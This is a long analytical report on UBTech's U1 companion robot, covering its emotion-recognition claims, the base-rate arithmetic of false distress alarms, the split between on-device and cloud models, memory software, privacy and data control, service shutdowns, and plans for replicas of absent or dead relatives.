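The U1 has to estimate how its user feels, because a lifelike face that smiles at bad news harms the conversation. It does this with a language model that UBTech calls Resonance-LM, which also produces the robot's replies. UBTech claims that the model recognises more than 20 emotional states with over 90 per cent accuracy. The company has not said how it tested this, and the figure is far above what researchers get from similar software.

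### One exchange, step by step

UBTech has only outlined how its system works, but conversational robots generally follow the same steps. Suppose a woman comes home, sits down beside her U1 and says in a flat voice, "It's nothing, I'm just a bit tired."

The U1 first has to notice that someone is talking to it. Most voice assistants wait for a wake word, such as "Alexa", but the U1 does not need one and judges from its surroundings when to step in, according to Cheng in *UBTech's UWorld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home*. Its microphones therefore have to stay on, and its software has to tell whether a remark is meant for the robot or for somebody on the phone.

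*Beyond a Machine*, a post on an online shop's blog, reports that the U1 has six microphones in addition to its two cameras. A voice reaches the nearest microphone slightly before the others, and software can use these differences in timing to locate the speaker and suppress noise from elsewhere. The robot then turns its head towards the speaker. The post also lists five motors in the neck, which supports the earlier estimate that the Pro's arms and legs have none.

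Next, the software turns her speech into text and looks for signs of emotion in her words, voice and face. The useful signs are the pitch, loudness and pace of her voice and small movements of her brows, eyelids and mouth. The U1's skin also senses the force and position of a touch, according to Cheng, so the way she leans on the robot could be another clue.

A model typically uses these signs to give each possible emotion a probability. The woman has denied that anything is wrong, but her voice suggests otherwise, so the result might be 50 per cent tired, 35 per cent sad and 15 per cent calm. With odds like these, it is safer for the robot to ask a question than to start consoling her.

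UBTech divides the reply between a fast system and a slow one, an idea from psychology, where many researchers distinguish quick, automatic judgements from slow, deliberate reasoning. The fast system reacts within about 500 milliseconds, while the slow one uses far larger models to prepare a considered answer. UBTech has not said what the fast reaction consists of, but it could be a concerned look and a short "Oh?". The slow system might then find in the robot's stored notes that the user had a job interview that morning, and ask how it went.

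A fast reaction can also come too early. If a user says, "I got the job, but I'd have to move away from my mother," a robot that smiles at the first half of the sentence will have the wrong expression for the second. An attentive but neutral expression would avoid this mistake, but the robot would seem less responsive.

Finally, a speech program turns the answer into sound, and the robot moves its lips and face to match. Cheng says the U1 has more than 300 composite micro-expressions, ten times the number that Jiao Jichao gave for the head. Cheng is probably counting combinations of the basic expressions.

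### What UBTech has disclosed about Resonance-LM

In its launch release, UBTECH calls the model the first "emotion-aware LLM designed for long-term companionship". Emotion-aware language models already existed, so the claim to be first depends on the phrase "for long-term companionship". In 2024, for example, the American company Hume AI released a voice assistant that adjusts its replies to the speaker's tone.

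Apart from that claim, the company has released four figures: the number of emotional states, the accuracy, the 500 milliseconds and the approximate size of the slow system's models. It has not listed the emotional states. It also has not said whose faces and voices it used in the test, who decided which answers were correct, or whether it gave the model only the face or also the words.

The base model is also unknown. Companies seldom train a large language model from scratch. They usually take an existing one, such as a model from Alibaba's openly available Qwen family, and train it further. UBTech describes its technology as fully proprietary, but that doesn't settle whether Resonance-LM started as another company's model. If it did, customers could learn much about its size and language skills from tests of the original.

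Outsiders have had to guess at the design. UBTech advertised the model as 养成系, a term from games in which the player raises a character over time. Chen Songqing, the founder of a Guangzhou technology company, took this to mean a language model that looks up stored information about its user before it replies (retrieval-augmented generation) and also adjusts to the user's emotional reactions, according to 每日经济新闻's *机器人伴侣来了！10天预售3800台 搭载养成系情感大模型* (2026). In such a design, the robot can seem to grow closer to its owner while the language model stays the same, because only the stored information changes.

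Chen added that such a product needs to learn from a lot of real conversation, and he was unsure whether UBTech could get enough. If UBTech used simulated people to train the model to recognise emotions, as it did to teach the robot to make expressions, the model learned from faces whose emotions a designer had chosen. Such faces are more like acting than everyday behaviour, and software recognises acted emotion much more easily than everyday emotion.

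### What a score of 90 per cent would measure

Researchers test an emotion recogniser on recordings already labelled with emotions such as "angry" or "sad", and count how often it gives the same label. The label is either the emotion an actor was told to show or the one that people watching the recording thought they saw. In both cases, the score measures agreement with the label, which may not match what the person in the recording felt.

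Emotion-recognition programs score higher on acted recordings because actors try to be understood. They show one emotion at a time, strongly, in good light and facing the camera. At home, feelings are often weak or mixed, people look down at their phones, and talking moves the mouth and cheeks. In *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers for facial affect recognition*, Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) tested the programs on 937 videos. The programs chose among six emotions and were right 48 to 62 per cent of the time. The two best came close to human observers on posed expressions, but all eight did worse on spontaneous ones.

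People also find it hard to recognise emotions. For *CREMA-D* (2014), Cao and colleagues filmed 91 actors speaking short sentences with one of five emotions or none. Viewers who could both see and hear the actors named the intended emotion 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent from the picture alone and 40.9 per cent from the sound alone. For *AffectNet* (2017), Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor had two people label the same photographs from the web, and they agreed on 60.7 per cent of them. Software cannot match both people 90 per cent of the time when they disagree with each other this often.

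Distinguishing more than 20 emotions is harder than distinguishing six. *GoEmotions* (2020), by Demszky and colleagues, shows this for written text. The researchers trained a language model on Reddit comments labeled with 27 emotions and a neutral category. They measured its performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model finds most cases of an emotion and is usually right when it reports one. The model scored 0.46 with all the labels and 0.64 when they were merged into six emotions and neutral.

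Newer models that combine video, sound and text still fall well short of UBTech's figure. *MME-Emotion* (2025) tested 20 of them on more than 6,000 video clips, and the best recognised 39.3 per cent of the emotions. Lian and colleagues (2025) built a model specially for emotion, *AffectGPT*, and tested it on nine sets of clips. It scored between 81 and 88 out of 100 at telling positive feelings from negative ones, and between 56 and 79 on basic emotions. It scored 62.5 on the test closest to UBTech's claim, which has a large, open vocabulary of emotions and uses acted scenes from Chinese films and television. The best models of late 2026 probably do better than these 2025 models, but UBTech would still have had to make a very large advance.

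Some test designs make 90 per cent accuracy easier to reach. The test may have used clear, acted clips, perhaps of the same people who appeared in the training data. It may have counted an answer as correct if the right emotion was among several guesses. Or most of the clips may have been neutral. If nine in ten were neutral, a program that always answered "neutral" would be 90 per cent accurate without recognising any emotion. A separate score for each emotion would show whether this had happened.

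### The dispute over whether faces reveal feelings

Even a perfect score on labelled clips would not show that the labels match what people feel. Many emotion recognition programs are based on the work of the American psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued from the 1960s on that a few basic emotions produce the same facial expressions everywhere. On this view, a scowl is a sign of anger that a camera can detect.

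Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed more than 1,000 studies in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* to find out whether people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion, and whether they make it only then. They found a link, but it was too weak to support either conclusion. Barrett told The Verge that angry people scowl less than 30 per cent of the time. People also scowl for other reasons, such as when they are concentrating. A robot that relied on scowls to detect anger would therefore miss most of it and sometimes mistake concentration for anger.

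Other psychologists reply that this test is too narrow. In *Mapping the Passions* (2019), Cowen, Sauter and colleagues agreed that six emotions with one fixed face each describe human expression poorly. They argued that people convey many more emotions through combinations of face, voice and posture, and that researchers should study the whole range. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen and other colleagues used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. Certain expressions tended to go with certain situations, such as weddings or fireworks, and about 70 per cent of this pattern held across 12 regions of the world.

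Barrett objected that the software had learned its categories from English-speaking raters in India, so it reproduced their judgements of what the faces meant. The study also linked expressions to situations and did not ask the people in the videos how they felt. Cowen, who founded Hume AI, has a commercial interest in the question.

The dispute is partly about how strong a link between emotion and expression must be to count as reliable. In *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled studies that measured both feelings and faces. The complete predicted expression accompanied the emotion in about 13 per cent of cases, and some part of it in about 23 per cent. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) replied in a comment titled *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*. An association can be real but much too weak for a robot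 to infer from it what one person feels at one moment.

Barrett's criticism applies most strongly to software that judges strangers from their faces. The U1 would have more information, because it hears what its user says and interacts with the same person every day. It could learn, for example, that its owner goes quiet when she is upset and frowns when she reads. The evidence supports combining several signals and adapting to each owner, as UBTech says the U1 does. But a model can learn an owner's habits only if it gets feedback on its mistakes, and most people do not correct a robot that misreads their mood.

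UBTech could directly measure how well the U1 reads its owners' emotions. Psychologists often prompt volunteers at random times of day to write down how they feel. If a few hundred owners did this for a month, the company could compare their answers with the robot's estimates. That comparison would be a much better measure of the robot's accuracy in daily life than any score on recorded clips.

### Why most alarms would be false

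Even if UBTech's figure holds in the home, the robot would be wrong most of the time when it reported a rare emotion. For example, if a user is distressed in 2 per cent of moments, and the robot judges 90 per cent of moments correctly whether or not the user is distressed, about 84 per cent of its reports of distress would be false.

Out of 1,000 moments, the user is distressed in 20. The robot notices 18 of these and misses two. In the other 980 moments it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, which produces 98 false alarms. It therefore raises 116 alarms, and only 18 of them are correct:

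0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.155

Although this detector is 90 per cent accurate, only about 15 per cent of its distress alarms are right, and its F1 score is only 0.26. If the robot checks for distress once a minute for four hours, it would raise about four correct alarms and about 24 false ones.

Engineers could make about 65 per cent of the alarms correct by cutting the error rate in calm moments from 10 per cent to 1. They could also make the robot wait for two alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, about 62 per cent of the alarms would then be correct, but the robot would catch only 81 per cent of real distress. In practice the errors would not be independent. If poor light or a sad-looking resting face makes the software wrongly detect sadness, it will do so again a minute later.

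The harm from a false alarm depends on what the robot does next. A gentle question does little harm, though two dozen in an evening would annoy almost anyone. Errors matter more in the uses UBTech advertises for vulnerable people. According to its release, the 100 robots it plans to donate are meant to offer "structured psychological support services". If such a robot alerted a relative or a doctor every time it detected distress, most of the alerts would be mistaken, and the people receiving them might soon stop responding. The two in 20 real cases that it missed would be even more serious.

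### Which processor the U1 uses

Reports disagree about the computer inside the robot. Chang said the Rockchip RK3588 processor runs the emotional model. 丁 lists the Ultra's configuration as "arm64+NVIDIA Jetson Orin". *Beyond a Machine* mentions up to 200 TOPS (trillion operations per second) on the device.

The RK3588 cannot supply 200 TOPS, because its AI accelerator reaches only 6, according to CNX Software's *Rockchip RK3588 datasheet available, SBC’s coming soon*. The Jetson Orin is a family of small computers for robots, and only the largest, the AGX Orin, exceeds 200 TOPS in Nvidia's current specifications. Nvidia originally rated the 32-gigabyte AGX Orin at 200 TOPS and now lists it at 241.

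The reports may all be partly right. "Arm64" is a processor design that many manufacturers use, including Rockchip in its RK3588. "Arm64+NVIDIA Jetson Orin" could therefore mean a Rockchip chip for routine work, such as handling the cameras and sound, and an Nvidia board for the AI. But the Orin has its own arm64 processors, so the phrase could also describe a single board. Or the models may differ, with a Rockchip chip in the Lite and an Orin in the Pro.

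The Ultra probably uses the Jetson Thor, the Orin's successor, which Nvidia released in 2025. The Thor's rating matches the figure UBTech gives for the Ultra.

| Computer | Trillion operations per second | Maximum memory | Room for a 50 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockchip RK3588 | 6 | 32 GB | No |
| Jetson AGX Orin, 32 GB | 241 | 32 GB | No |
| Jetson AGX Orin, 64 GB | 275 | 64 GB | Barely |
| Jetson Thor | 2,070 | 128 GB | Yes |

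The Thor's lead over the Orin is smaller than it looks, because Nvidia rates the Thor on 4-bit calculations and the Orin on 8-bit calculations, which take more work.

Power is also a constraint. The AGX Orin modules draw between 15 and 60 watts. If the U1's battery supplies about 100 watts over four hours, as estimated earlier, an Orin at full power would use more than half of that, not counting the power needed to move the robot's face. UBTech therefore has good reason to limit the computing done on the robot.

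### Why deep answers need the cloud

The slow system is too large for most of these computers. 刁 gives its size as 千亿级参数, meaning on the order of 100 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The English release puts it at "hundreds of billions". Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, but can compress it to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. Even then, the smaller figure requires

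100 billion × 4 bits = 400 billion bits = 50 billion bytes, or 50 GB.

That rules out the RK3588 and the smaller AGX Orin, which have at most 32 GB. The 64 GB Orin could hold the model but would have only 14 GB left for the operating system, cameras, speech software and conversation.

It would also be slow. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and an ordinary model has to read all its parameters from memory for each one. The AGX Orin reads 204.8 GB a second, so it could produce at most

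204.8 / 50 ≈ 4 tokens a second.

That is only slightly faster than normal English speech, which runs at about three tokens a second. Real systems are slower than the theoretical maximum, and a reasoning model produces many tokens before it starts to answer. At four tokens a second, the user would wait 100 seconds for 400 tokens of reasoning.

Some large models avoid the speed problem by using only a fraction of their parameters for each token, a design called a "mixture of experts". If a model used a tenth of them, the Orin could in theory produce about 40 tokens a second. But the model would still take up 50 GB of memory, because the next token may need a different tenth.

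The Pro and the Lite therefore almost certainly send harder questions to remote servers. The Ultra, if it has a Thor, could run a 100-billion-parameter model by itself. A 300-billion-parameter model would need 150 GB and would not fit on the Ultra either.

For the fast system, a model with eight billion parameters would take up 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and an AGX Orin could run it at up to 51 tokens a second, many times the speed of speech. Models of this size can chat fluently, remind someone about medicine and respond sensibly to "I'm just a bit tired", but they store less knowledge than larger models and make more mistakes in long or complicated discussions. Even the RK3588 has room for one, though it would run the model more slowly.

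This helps explain why reports differ on whether the U1 uses the cloud. Chang wrote that the emotional model runs locally and that the robot stores user data on the device. Cheng and 丁 wrote more cautiously that the robot processes data locally first and uses the cloud only when necessary. The two accounts can both be true if the fast system runs in the robot and the slow one runs elsewhere. If the slow system runs on a server, at least some of what the user says must leave the house. What the company then keeps depends on how it handles the robot's memory.

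### How long the robot takes to reply

*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers, Enfield and colleagues, 2009) found an average gap of about 200 milliseconds between yes-or-no questions and their replies across ten languages. People reply this quickly because they start preparing an answer before the other person has finished. UBTech's figure of 500 milliseconds would be noticeably slower than a person but quick for a machine.

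The figure applies only to the fast system, and UBTech has not said from what point it measures the delay. People pause mid-sentence, so a robot cannot be sure that someone has finished speaking until there has been a short silence. Suppose the robot waits 300 milliseconds, then needs 100 to finish turning the speech into text, 50 for the round trip to a server, 500 for the large model to begin its answer and 150 to start the voice. The user would wait 1.1 seconds. If the model reasons first, the wait could be several times longer.

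Such a pause can change what a reply seems to mean. Roberts, Margutti and Takano (2011) played American, Italian and Japanese listeners short recorded exchanges in which one speaker agreed to a request or with an opinion. The longer the silence before "yes", the less willing the speaker seemed. Owners may make allowances for a robot, but a two-second pause after "Are you glad I'm home?" could still make a companion's "yes" sound reluctant. A quick nod or "mm" from the fast system can cover part of the gap.

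Nobody seems to have timed the U1's replies at the launch, where 杨 and 王 found them slightly late and 罗 noticed no delay. Viewers of UBTech's promotional videos in June had already complained that the robot reacted slowly and stiffly and showed limited intelligence, according to 每日经济新闻. These impressions need not conflict, because the robot should reply quickly to a greeting it can answer by itself and more slowly to an unexpected question that goes to a server. A presenter who knows which questions work well can also make a robot seem faster than it will be with a stranger.

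The U1 uses Wi-Fi, so a weak signal at home will also delay the slow system's answers. If the connection fails, a Pro or Lite would have to rely on the smaller model inside it. UBTech has not said how much conversation the robot can manage offline.

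## What the robot remembers and who controls the data

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. It can use only what it learned in training and the text it is given, called its context. For the U1 to ask about a job interview that its owner mentioned four days ago, other software must save a note about the interview and add it to the context at the right moment. UBTech calls this software Agent Memory OS. The company has disclosed little about how it works, but most chatbot memory systems follow the same few steps, and researchers have measured how often those steps fail.

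### From a remark to a memory

The simplest method would be to save every word and show the model all of it before each reply. Two hours of conversation a day, at 150 words a minute, comes to 18,000 words, or roughly 24,000 tokens. Even a model that can read a million tokens at once would run out of room in six weeks. It would also be slow. In *Mem0* (2025), Chhikara, Khant and colleagues tested this method on long conversations between two people. The model answered 72.9 per cent of questions correctly, but one answer in twenty took 17 seconds or longer. Their own system, which saves short notes instead, cut those 17 seconds to 1.4 but answered 66.9 per cent correctly.

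Suppose the U1's owner says on a Monday, "I've got an interview at the children's hospital on Thursday, and I feel sick about it." A language model picks out details worth keeping, such as the interview, the place and her nerves. It has to replace "Thursday" with a date, because the word will mean a different day next week. In Mem0, the software then looks up similar notes and uses a language model to choose whether to add a note, change or delete an old one, or do nothing. If the owner says on Tuesday that the hospital has moved the interview to Friday, the system should correct the date rather than record a second interview.

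Finding the note again can be harder than saving it. Software usually converts each note into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and searches for notes close to what the user has just said. But "I'm just a bit tired" has little in common with a note about a hospital. Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) therefore combined relevance with two other measures in *Generative Agents*, a study of simulated villagers with memories:

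score = relevance + importance + recency

Each measure runs from 0 to 1. The language model rates a note's importance when saving it, and recency falls by 0.5 per cent for each hour the note goes unused. By Friday evening, 72 hours after its last use, the interview note would have a recency of 0.995^72 ≈ 0.70. It would also have an importance of 0.8 and a relevance of only 0.3, for a total of 1.80. A note about last night's soup would have a higher recency of 0.89 and the same relevance, but an importance of only 0.1, for a total of 1.29. The software copies the highest-scoring notes into the context beside the owner's remark, so the model can generate a question about how the interview went.

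### Stale facts and false memories

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 questions to test whether chat assistants recall facts, keep track of changes to those facts and decline to answer when they lack the information. In a pilot with short chat histories, GPT-4o answered 92 per cent of questions correctly when given the whole conversation. ChatGPT, using the same model with its own memory feature, answered 58 per cent correctly. It tended to overwrite important facts as the number of conversations grew.

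Newer systems do much better. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that scored up to 91.4 per cent on the same test. With an open model of 20 billion parameters, the system scored 83.6 per cent, while the model alone, reading the full text, scored 39 per cent. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size needs about 10 GB, so it would fit on the Nvidia board that some reports place inside the U1. A robot can therefore have a good memory without sending its notes to a server.

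The standard histories in LongMemEval hold about 115,000 tokens, which is less than five days of conversation at two hours a day. Errors have far longer to build up in a companion that someone keeps for years. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used conversations of more than a million tokens and checked the stored notes as well as the final answers. The tested systems tended to make things up while extracting and updating notes, and these errors then spread to the answers.

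A robot with an outdated note might wish its owner luck on the wrong day, which she can easily correct. A false memory can do more harm. If she mentions her neighbour's chemotherapy and the system's note leaves out the neighbour, the robot may treat her as a cancer patient for months. When two notes contradict each other, the robot's reply depends on which one the search finds. A wrong note can also change the robot's tone without coming up in conversation, so the owner would have to read the notes to find some errors.

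### What UBTech has disclosed about Agent Memory OS

In its launch release, UBTech describes the software as a "cross-temporal memory system" for a "persistent digital life framework". According to Cheng, this means the robot is supposed to keep recording and responding to changes in the user's condition for as long as the product lasts. According to *Beyond a Machine*, a post on a shop's blog, the memory combines maps of the home, personal relationships, timelines and preferences, so that the robot can remember relatives, habits and important dates. The post is a weak source, but the robot would need this kind of information for the conversations UBTech advertises.

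"OS" stands for operating system, and probably means that other parts of the robot's software rely on the memory. *ABot-AgentOS*, a robot system that its developers described in July 2026, has a similar name and a clearer design. It sits above the motor-control software and handles planning, memory from several senses, and the division of work between the robot and the cloud. Its developers also built a test for such systems, with more than 200 tasks in 16 settings. UBTech has not released results from a test like this for the U1.

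The U1 almost certainly stores notes rather than recordings of everything it sees. Video from two cameras, at a modest 2 megabits a second each, would fill about 43 gigabytes a day. The 18,000 words of a day's conversation take up about 0.1 megabytes as plain text, so a year's worth would fit into 40 megabytes, and lack of space is no reason to keep a user's conversations on a server.

### A character that starts on the phone

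Buyers could talk to their robot through the UWORLD app before it was delivered. 顾 reported at the launch that they could use the app immediately, and that the robot would gradually develop the character that best suited them. *Beyond a Machine* gives 15 July as the starting date and adds that memories from the app will move to the physical robot on delivery. It also describes a tool called Wanxiang Mirror, which lets users choose a personality, voice and appearance, although the physical robot's face is fixed.

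The software can give each owner's robot its own character by adding a short description to the language model's context, such as "warm, teases a little, never gives advice unless asked", and revising it as notes about the user's reactions accumulate. The speech program can change the voice separately. The same description and notes can produce much the same character on a phone and in a robot if both use the same language model. If UBTech replaces the model, the character may change even though all the memories are kept.

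The app also gives buyers a reason not to cancel. They had paid only a refundable deposit, and deliveries were planned to start nine weeks after 15 July. By then, buyers might have told the character a lot about themselves. 顾 reported that the JD.com shop doesn't accept returns without a reason once the robot ships. In *优必选：一场关于“孤独与两性关系”的商业化实验* (2026), 艾 writes that the more people use a companion, the more data it has and the better its replies suit them, which makes leaving harder.

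The claim that memories stay on the robot cannot apply to those nine weeks, because the robot had not yet been delivered. The memories must have been on the buyer's phone, on a server or on both. A buyer who wants local storage needs to know whether UBTech deletes any server copy after transferring the memories to the robot, and what happens to the conversations of people who cancel.

### Listening without a wake word

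In a smart speaker, a small program listens for a wake word and discards everything else within seconds. The U1 has no such filter, because what UBTech calls a "proactive care engine" determines when the robot should speak. To respond to a sigh, the robot must first analyse it. The robot therefore has to process nearly everything people say near it, although it need not save all of it or send it anywhere. 罗 likewise noted that proactive interaction inevitably involves collecting and processing large amounts of user data.

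Even devices with a wake word sometimes activate by mistake. *When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) reports up to 0.95 false activations an hour in smart speakers exposed to television programmes. The U1 has to judge from context whether a remark is meant for it, which is harder than recognising a word, so it will probably make more mistakes. If a character in a television drama says "My husband has left me", the robot may console its owner, and the memory software may record a separation that never happened.

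Visitors such as cleaners and friends are another difficulty because, unlike the owner, they have not accepted UBTech's terms. To address this, the robot could learn only the owner's voice and face and save nothing from anybody else. It would still have to analyse visitors briefly to find that they do not match, but it could then discard the data. But the U1 is supposed to remember relatives, which requires keeping at least some lasting information about other people.

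The robot can also reveal a memory to the wrong person in the room. If the owner has told it that she wants to leave her job, it would breach her confidence by asking about this in front of a colleague, even if no data left the house. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of judgement in *CIMemories* by giving language models detailed profiles of invented users and tasks that called for only some of the facts. The worst model revealed up to 69 per cent of the facts that it should have kept back. GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1 per cent after one task to 9.6 per cent after 40. The models knew the recipient in these written tasks, whereas the U1 also has to notice who has come in.

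### What "stored on the device" leaves out

UBTech describes its privacy design as three layers: local-first processing, minimal dependence on the cloud and hardware safeguards that the user controls. It says that users own their data and can view, export and delete it at any time. According to eWeek, the company also said during the presale that personal memories stay on the robot. Jiao Jichao told 罗 that UBTech uses simulated people for training, which should keep owners' conversations out of the training data. The robot may still send those conversations to a server to get an answer.

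Even if the complete memory stays on the robot, its most sensitive parts can pass through a server one by one. When the Pro or the Lite sends a hard question to UBTech's large model, it must also send the relevant notes for the model to take the owner's past into account. For the question "Should I ring my sister?", these might include a quarrel over money and their mother's illness. If the robot sends 20 such questions a day with ten notes each, the server receives 200 notes, many of them repeats. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same weakness in systems that use the cloud to manage memories.

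Encryption protects the notes on their way to the server, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them before the model can read them. The robot could reveal less by replacing names and places with labels such as "relative A" and restoring them when the answer comes back. This would hide the sister's identity, but the server would still receive the details of the quarrel. UBTech could also delete each request as soon as it has answered it. "Minimal" cloud dependence could include both measures or neither. Cheng says the company avoids uploads "unless necessary" but doesn't explain what counts as necessary.

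UBTech's privacy policies for its cheaper products describe how it has handled user data before. UBTECH's *AI LINKY Privacy Policy* (2026) covers a talking device that sings and dances on command. The device sends users' speech to Alibaba Cloud for recognition, answers with Alibaba's Qwen model and keeps conversations as its memory "for a certain period of time". The company stores the personal data it collects on servers in mainland China, and may use it to improve its services and develop new features. It warns that the device cannot keep different users' conversations separate, and advises caution when several people are present. UBTECH's *AI Wukong Robot Privacy Policy* (2026) also provides for sending voice data to Alibaba Cloud, but the company does not store the live camera picture that users see in the app.

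Neither policy applies to the U1, which costs far more and has a much more powerful computer. But they show that UBTech has relied on another company's servers and language model for conversation, so a buyer should not assume the U1 is different until its own policy makes that clear. When the Mozilla Foundation reviewed an earlier UBTech toy in *Ubtech Jimu Robot Kits*, its reviewers spent hours looking for the policy that covered the toy's app. UBTech now says in *Privacy Protection* that it assesses privacy risks throughout product development.

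The more companies are involved, the harder it is to establish who controls the data. *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）* (2026), by 陈文昊, 原舒仪 and 李诗 of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, advises finding out who chooses the model, who decides what the data is for and who can update or stop the robot remotely. It warns that a supplier's model update can stop existing precautions from working. 李智 and 陈盈盈 argue in *具身智能体数据隐私风险的合作治理* (2025) that robots of this kind weaken people's control over their personal information and make it hard to hold anyone responsible for a leak.

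The hardware safeguards could give owners more certainty than any policy, depending on what they are. Energize Lab, another robot maker, supplies a magnetic cover that blocks the camera completely. A camera cover, or a switch that disconnects the microphones, works even if the software is faulty or malicious. But the owner loses features they paid for, because the U1 cannot read faces with its cameras covered or hold a conversation with its microphones disconnected.

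Outsiders can check some of UBTech's promises by recording what the robot sends over Wi-Fi. *Cybersecurity AI: Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) describes such a test of Unitree's G1 humanoid, which sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. Encryption might hide the content of the U1's messages, but their timing and size would still show whether the robot transmits when nobody is talking to it.

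An intruder could use the same cameras and microphones to watch and listen in a living room or bedroom. Researchers took over a humanoid robot and controlled its movements at the GEEKCON security contest in 2025, 艾 reports. A hijacked Pro could do little physical harm without working limbs, but an attacker who reached its memory would get a summary of everything the owner had confided in it.

### Deletion, repair and resale

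To delete a memory as most owners would expect, the software has to delete the original note, then track and delete everything it derived from that note. A note about a job interview, for example, may also have shaped a weekly summary ("anxious about work") and the description of the robot's character ("reassure her about her career"). Copies may remain in the app, in a backup or in a server's records. For AI LINKY, UBTECH evaluates each deletion request and says it cannot delete data that a user has shared with a third party.

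Owners may not know what to ask for. Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 users about this kind of memory for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* and noted that little research exists on how people understand it. A screen listing the notes would help, particularly if it showed which remark each note came from.

With local storage, several years of memories could disappear if the circuit board holding the only copy fails. A backup on UBTech's servers would prevent that but weaken the privacy promise, whereas an encrypted backup on the owner's own computer would avoid both problems. 新浪极客前线's *优必选·优世界U1机器人伴侣官方正品 11.98万起售后为何成核心风险？* (2026) pointed out at the launch that UBTech had not promised to move memories to a repaired or replacement robot, or explained how to erase them before a resale.

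The Pro costs 169,800 yuan, so a used one will probably find a buyer. The seller needs a reset that destroys the robot's notes, any stored faces and voices, and the link to the app account. The usual method is to encrypt the memory and then delete the key, which makes the data unreadable at once. The buyer needs assurance that the seller's phone can no longer access the robot's cameras.

### When the maker turns off the servers

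Several makers of companion products have shut down their services. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round failed. Its $800 robot for children, Moxie, relied on the cloud for conversation, so parents had to explain to their children why it would soon stop talking. Embodied later released OpenMoxie, software that let owners run a replacement server on a home computer. Owners had to update the robot before the original service ended, and the replacement still sent conversations to a commercial language model. In 2019 Jibo, a home robot from 2017, played a message warning owners that its servers would soon shut down.

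People can grieve such a loss even without a physical robot. *Deletion, departure, death* (Banks, 2024) surveyed 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023. Some described the closure as a death, and some tried to rebuild their companion in another app. A company can also cause distress while its service keeps running. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) studied users of the app Replika after its maker removed erotic conversation in 2023. Users who felt their companion had become someone else mourned the old one.

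UBTech has far larger cash reserves than Embodied had, so it is more likely to drop the U1 because of poor sales than to go bankrupt. Under its AI LINKY policy, a company that takes over the data in a merger or bankruptcy must follow the policy or ask users for their consent again, but it doesn't have to keep the robot talking.

How much a U1 could still do after a shutdown depends on how the work is divided between its two systems. If the fast system and the notes are stored on the robot, it could still chat, recognise its owner and remember what she has told it, but it would lose its more considered answers. If logging in, speech recognition or the memory search needs a server, it could end up like Moxie. An owner can test this by switching off the Wi-Fi, restarting the robot and asking what she told it last week.

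## Robots made to resemble absent or dead relatives

UBTech also plans to build U1s that look and sound like particular people. At the June launch, it promised to give away 100 of these replicas during 2026. A replica has to meet a higher standard than an ordinary U1, because its owner will compare it with someone they knew. The person it copies may also never have agreed to be copied.

### What UBTech promised, and to whom

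The donation of 100 robots is part of UBTECH's "Human-Robot Companionship Initiative". Software will reconstruct a person's face in 3D and copy their voice to recreate what the English release calls "designated individuals". If all the robots were Pros, they would be worth about 17 million yuan at list price, before customisation. The programme can reach only a tiny fraction of the more than 90 million adults who UBTECH says live alone in China and the 118 million older people whose children it says have left home.

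The English release names families in hardship, older people living alone and children separated from a parent, but does not mention the dead. For these recipients, the designated individual could be a mother who works in another province. Cheng's article, from the Chinese site 36Kr, instead lists older people whose children have left home and two groups in which a relative has died: families that have lost their only child and the families of officially recognised martyrs.

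艾 gives the same list as Cheng and explicitly says that the robots can reproduce the looks and voices of dead relatives and friends. Zhou had also named a lost relative as one form a robot could take, according to 南方+'s report from the launch. The plan in China therefore included robots resembling dead relatives, although the English release left them out. Ulanoff (2026), in *UBTech just introduced its first full-size Ultra-Bionic humanoid robot*, drew the same conclusion and called replicas of loved ones "a hard no".

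In its release, UBTech said only that the donations would take place in 2026 and did not explain how it would choose the families. No handover of a replica was publicly known by early December of that year.

Customers have received conflicting information about customisation. According to 丁, UWORLD's website offers a high-end service that uses data on a person's appearance and voice to make a custom robot. But the JD.com shop, which offers a choice only of hairstyle, clothes and make-up, told 顾 that nothing more would be possible in the short term. They are probably describing different products. The shop sells a standard Pro, while the website invites orders for single robots that a workshop could make by hand. Each new face would still need its own mould, so custom robots would be slow and expensive to build, and 100 individual faces by the end of December is an ambitious target.

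### Copying the face and body

In 2016, Nishogakusha University in Tokyo and Hiroshi Ishiguro presented an android of the novelist Natsume Soseki, who died in 1916. They took the face from a scan of his death mask. They had no recording of his voice, so they used his grandson's. Most families today have plenty of recordings of their relatives but no cast of the face.

Software can estimate a face's shape from photographs. Blanz and Vetter introduced the standard approach in *A Morphable Model for the Synthesis of 3D Faces* (1999), after scanning 200 people. They described any face as the average face plus a weighted sum of typical differences:

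face = average + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

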